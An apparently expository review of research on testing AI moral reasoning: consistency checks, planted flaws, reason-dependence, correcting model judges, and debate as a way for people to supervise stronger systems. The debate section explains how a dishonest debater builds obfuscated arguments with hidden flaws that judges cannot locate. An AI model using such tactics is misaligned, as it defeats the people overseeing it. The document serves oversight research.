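*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three recent models on medical decisions that depended on a patient's values. Rewording the values changed fewer than 9 percent of the models' choices on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3 percent that changed when the researchers repeated the same text. The choices changed far more often when the researchers reversed the values, so that the patient preferred the other treatment. The reversal is essential because a model that always chose the first treatment would pass the rewording check. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) also found that models from five families kept at least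 nine of ten verdicts after rewording, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) collected 129,156 judgments of everyday quarrels from four models while varying how the quarrels were told and how the instructions were arranged. Verdicts changed mostly in morally ambiguous cases. A thoughtful person might also waver on these, so a test should let models answer that a case is unclear. A model that calls a quarrel a close call in two versions of the prompt is more helpful than one that firmly sides with a different person in each.

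Reversing the order of the options is an even simpler check. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, repeatedly showed five models pairs of wrongs, such as a betrayal and an act of cruelty, and asked which was worse. If a model rates cruelty as worse than betrayal and betrayal as worse than disobedience, it should also rate cruelty as worse than disobedience. Without this property, called transitivity, the choices can't come from any ranking of wrongs. In 36 of 60 sets of choices, a single ranking fitted the model's majority choices. But when the researchers reversed the order within each pair, the ranking changed or broke down in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

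Averaging hid the problem, because when Wasson and colleagues combined all of each model's choices, four of the five models appeared to have sensible and very similar rankings. Suppose, for example, that a model picks the betrayal as worse 90 percent of the time when it comes first and 20 percent when it comes second. The average is 55 percent, which looks like a mild preference that the model didn't show in either order. Researchers should therefore check each order separately before averaging. The models in this experiment had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better in ordinary use.

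Consistency can also improve without any improvement in judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from a given ethical standpoint, compared them in pairs, and learned to write more like the winners. After training, reversing the options changed 6.6 percent of its verdicts on a separate set of difficult dilemmas, down from 14.3 percent. But it sided with the narrator about as often as before (44.0 percent, compared with 45.3), and it became slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables (53.4 percent correct, down from 56.5). It also used "must" and "should" much more, because it favoured those words when judging arguments. Passing a consistency check is therefore only weak evidence for a system, especially if its developers trained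 it to pass, though failing one is good evidence against it.

### Planting a flaw

Researchers can also put a flaw in a sound argument, for example by changing "some" to "all" in one premise, or by using "free" to mean "uncaused" at the start and "not coerced" at the end. They then know where the flaw is, even if nobody knows whether the conclusion is true.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) applied this method to AI systems that review scientific papers. The researchers damaged the papers' reasoning and found that the reviewers missed the flaws. They also made harmless changes, such as switching from American to British spelling, to see whether irrelevant edits affected the reviews. People checked 92 of the damaging edits and judged that 90 percent made the paper unsound but only 79 percent were minimal. Without this check, reviewers could have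 lost marks for missing flaws that weren't there, or gained them for noticing clumsy editing instead of bad reasoning.

A system that finds fault with everything would catch every planted flaw, so the test also needs sound arguments. *The Memory Trap* (2026) includes 40 of them in a test of whether models notice fallacies, and distinguishes replies that express doubt from those that allege a fallacy. Two models confirmed that the 40 arguments were sound. For philosophical arguments, people should do this check instead, because a specialist might dispute a premise that looks harmless to a model.

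### Stating an opponent's view

Someone who can't explain why thoughtful people hold a view is in a poor position to judge it. To test this, researchers could ask several Kantians and an AI system to defend the claim that it is wrong to lie to a murderer. Other Kantians would then read all the defences without knowing who wrote them, and say which they would sign. If they rejected the system's defence much more often than the others, the system would have missed something that matters to them. The raters wouldn't have to agree with anyone outside their school.

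Nobody appears to have published this experiment for philosophical views. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It had four models argue both sides of moral and other contentious questions. Of 300 initial questions, the study kept only the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same after rewording. The models won more debates when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. But another model, comparing the arguments directly, rated those for the side they had opposed as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. Models can apparently write good arguments for views they don't favour, but a high rating from a model doesn't show that people who hold those views would accept the arguments.

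### Whether the reasons matter

A system may give a good reason that has no influence on its verdict. Suppose it says that Ben lied, and gives as its reason that he wanted his boss to believe something false. Researchers could change the story so that Ben had misunderstood the question and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If the system still said that he lied, but gave a different reason, its verdict probably didn't depend on the first reason.

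This inference is not certain, because a verdict can have two good reasons. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) addresses this problem in law. It keeps the facts of a case the same, changes which legal provision the model has to apply, and focuses on cases where the two provisions call for different outcomes. A model that mentions each provision but gives the same verdict both times is wrong at least once. *RFEval* (2026) instead inserts a plausible but false step into a model's reasoning to see whether the final answer follows from it.

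Kasat and colleagues compared the moral reasons models gave with the choices they made. The two usually matched, but some models cited universal principles while choosing actions that the researchers associated with obeying rules or meeting other people's expectations. This mismatch is weaker evidence than a changed story, because the same action can have several justifications. Someone might refuse to steal a drug because the law forbids it, or because they think everyone has a right to their property.

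Testers can also question a model about its reasons. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), a model answers critical questions about what it wrote about a dilemma. Two other models grade whether its answers are believable, relevant and sufficient, and people review the grades where the two disagree. The quality grades don't depend on whether the model keeps its original position, which is sensible because a model that gives up a bad reason has reasoned well.

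### Correcting a model judge

People can't read every answer in a large test, so researchers often use model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of the answers and using their labels to correct the judge's overall figure. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula in this form:

corrected rate = (judge's acceptance rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

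Sensitivity is the share of good items that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad items that it accepts. In the Counterexample Game, the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had a sensitivity of 87.5 percent and a false-positive rate of 47.1 percent, measured against the human verdicts on 60 counterexamples. It accepted 60 percent of them overall. Drucker and Mahowald don't report a corrected rate, but simple arithmetic on their counts gives:

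(0.60 − 0.471) / (0.875 − 0.471) = 0.32

This is the 32 percent that the people accepted. The formula had to give this result, because the error rates came from the same 60 counterexamples.

The correction would be more useful for the counterexamples that nobody rated. Over all ten rounds, the judge accepted 36 percent of the counterexamples written by Opus. Using the same error rates gives:

(0.36 − 0.471) / (0.875 − 0.471) = −0.27

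The share of good counterexamples can't be negative, so the judge's error rates must have been different in the rest of the chains. People would have to label samples from the early, middle and late rounds to measure those rates.

The same problem arises when researchers compare two systems. Suppose that 30 percent of each system's counterexamples are good, and that the judge accepts 87.5 percent of the good ones from both. It accepts 47.1 percent of the bad ones from the first system but 60 percent from the second, which writes more confidently. The judge then accepts 59 percent of the first system's counterexamples and 68 percent of the second's. If researchers correct both figures using the judge's error rates on the first system, they estimate that 30 and 52 percent of the counterexamples are good. The correction increases the false difference between the systems from 9 points to 22.

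Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that using the same judge error rates for two models can reverse the result of comparing them. In one comparison of answers to biology questions, this made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately on each model's answers. The risk is greatest when the judge's sensitivity is only slightly higher than its false-positive rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them, and a small difference magnifies every mistake.

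Fiedler also tested a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Suppose people accept 10 of 100 late counterexamples, and the judge accepts 15 of the same 100 but 20 percent of all late counterexamples. The labelled sample then seems to contain slightly fewer good counterexamples than the full set. Researchers could add part of the five-point difference to the human figure of 10 percent. Adding half would give an estimate of 12.5 percent. How much they add depends on how well the judge's verdicts track people's. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed better with poor judges. Both methods estimate only what the human raters would have accepted, so neither can correct a mistake that the raters share.

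### Debate between models

A person judging a difficult argument could also have two AI systems argue opposite sides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this kind of debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that a falsehood would be harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge would only have to follow the objections and replies.

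In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a serious problem they found when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that nobody could find. One way to do this is to choose a claim that would probably be true if the dishonest answer were right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true otherwise. The debater argues from that claim and then repeats the step. After enough steps, some of the claims are probably false, but neither debater knows which. If one of 100 steps is bad and the judge has time to check five at random, the judge has only a 5 percent chance of finding it.

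Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that it can force a draw in debates where a debater loses by failing to find a flaw. The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because a correct argument may also be long, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that it contains a mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution, in which one system divides its argument into smaller claims and another estimates how probable each one is. The paper proves that an honest system can win, but only if its argument is "stable", meaning roughly that small errors in those estimates don't overturn the conclusion.

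Cooper and colleagues think the problem is at least as relevant in philosophy, where even a short argument can cause it. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. Everyone can see that the conclusion is false, but philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about where the mistake is. In other cases the surprising conclusion may be true, and the failure to find a flaw in the argument is a reason to take it seriously.

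Barnes and Christiano's remedy for ambiguity is more promising for philosophy. If a debater uses "free" in one sense and later in another, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved before the change about what the word meant. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning has become convenient.

Experiments on questions with known answers give debate some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy didn't improve (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after). The debate helped people whose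 beliefs had misled them, but they were still not very accurate, since guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, although the drop could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found better results with model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. They reached 78.5 percent accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate did better than several other methods of supervision, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became more capable.

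These results may not carry over to conceptual questions. According to earlier research that Carro and colleagues review, debate helps mainly when the debaters know more than the judge, for example because they have read a text that the judge hasn't. An AI system may know more of the literature on free will than its user, but nobody has shown that it is better at telling which side is right. A debate about free will may also end in conflicting intuitions about the same case, without the kind of date or measurement that can settle a factual debate.

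In their earlier experiment, which used moral questions, Carro and colleagues could measure which side won but not whether the debate had made the judge more accurate. They found that the second speaker had an unfair advantage when the debaters took turns. Researchers can remove this bias by having both sides write at once and reversing the order in which the judge reads their arguments, but the winning side may still be wrong.

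### Whether people reason better afterwards

An adviser could be useful even if nobody can tell whether its conclusions are true, because it might help people reason better. Researchers can test directly whether it does. They should choose how to measure reasoning before collecting results, because otherwise they could try several measures and report only the one on which the system did well.

Whether advice changes someone's mind is a poor measure of its quality, since bad arguments can also change minds. Satisfaction is a poor measure too. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers showed people moral reasoning with planted errors. The readers' trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they noticed the errors, and they missed omissions more often than contradictions or invented facts. Someone like Maria could therefore be satisfied with advice that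 left out what her brother had given up.

A better measure would be how well people judge new arguments without help. Researchers could randomly divide several hundred people who are unsure about free will into three groups. One would discuss the question with an AI system for half an hour, another would spend the same time reading an encyclopedia article, and the third would do something unrelated. Before and afterwards, everyone would pick the one that works from pairs of arguments, look for a missing consideration in a piece of advice, and explain the view they reject to someone who holds it. The arguments should concern a related question that the system hasn't discussed, such as whether people deserve punishment, so that participants can't repeat what they have read.

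Carro and colleagues included a test of this kind in their study of debate. After reading a debate, some people answered a different question on the same general topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. The researchers describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the change was not close to statistically significant. A study of philosophical advice would need more people, and it should test them again months later, because the persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded by then. If the people who read the encyclopedia article improved just as much, talking with the AI system would have helped people's reasoning no more than reading the article.
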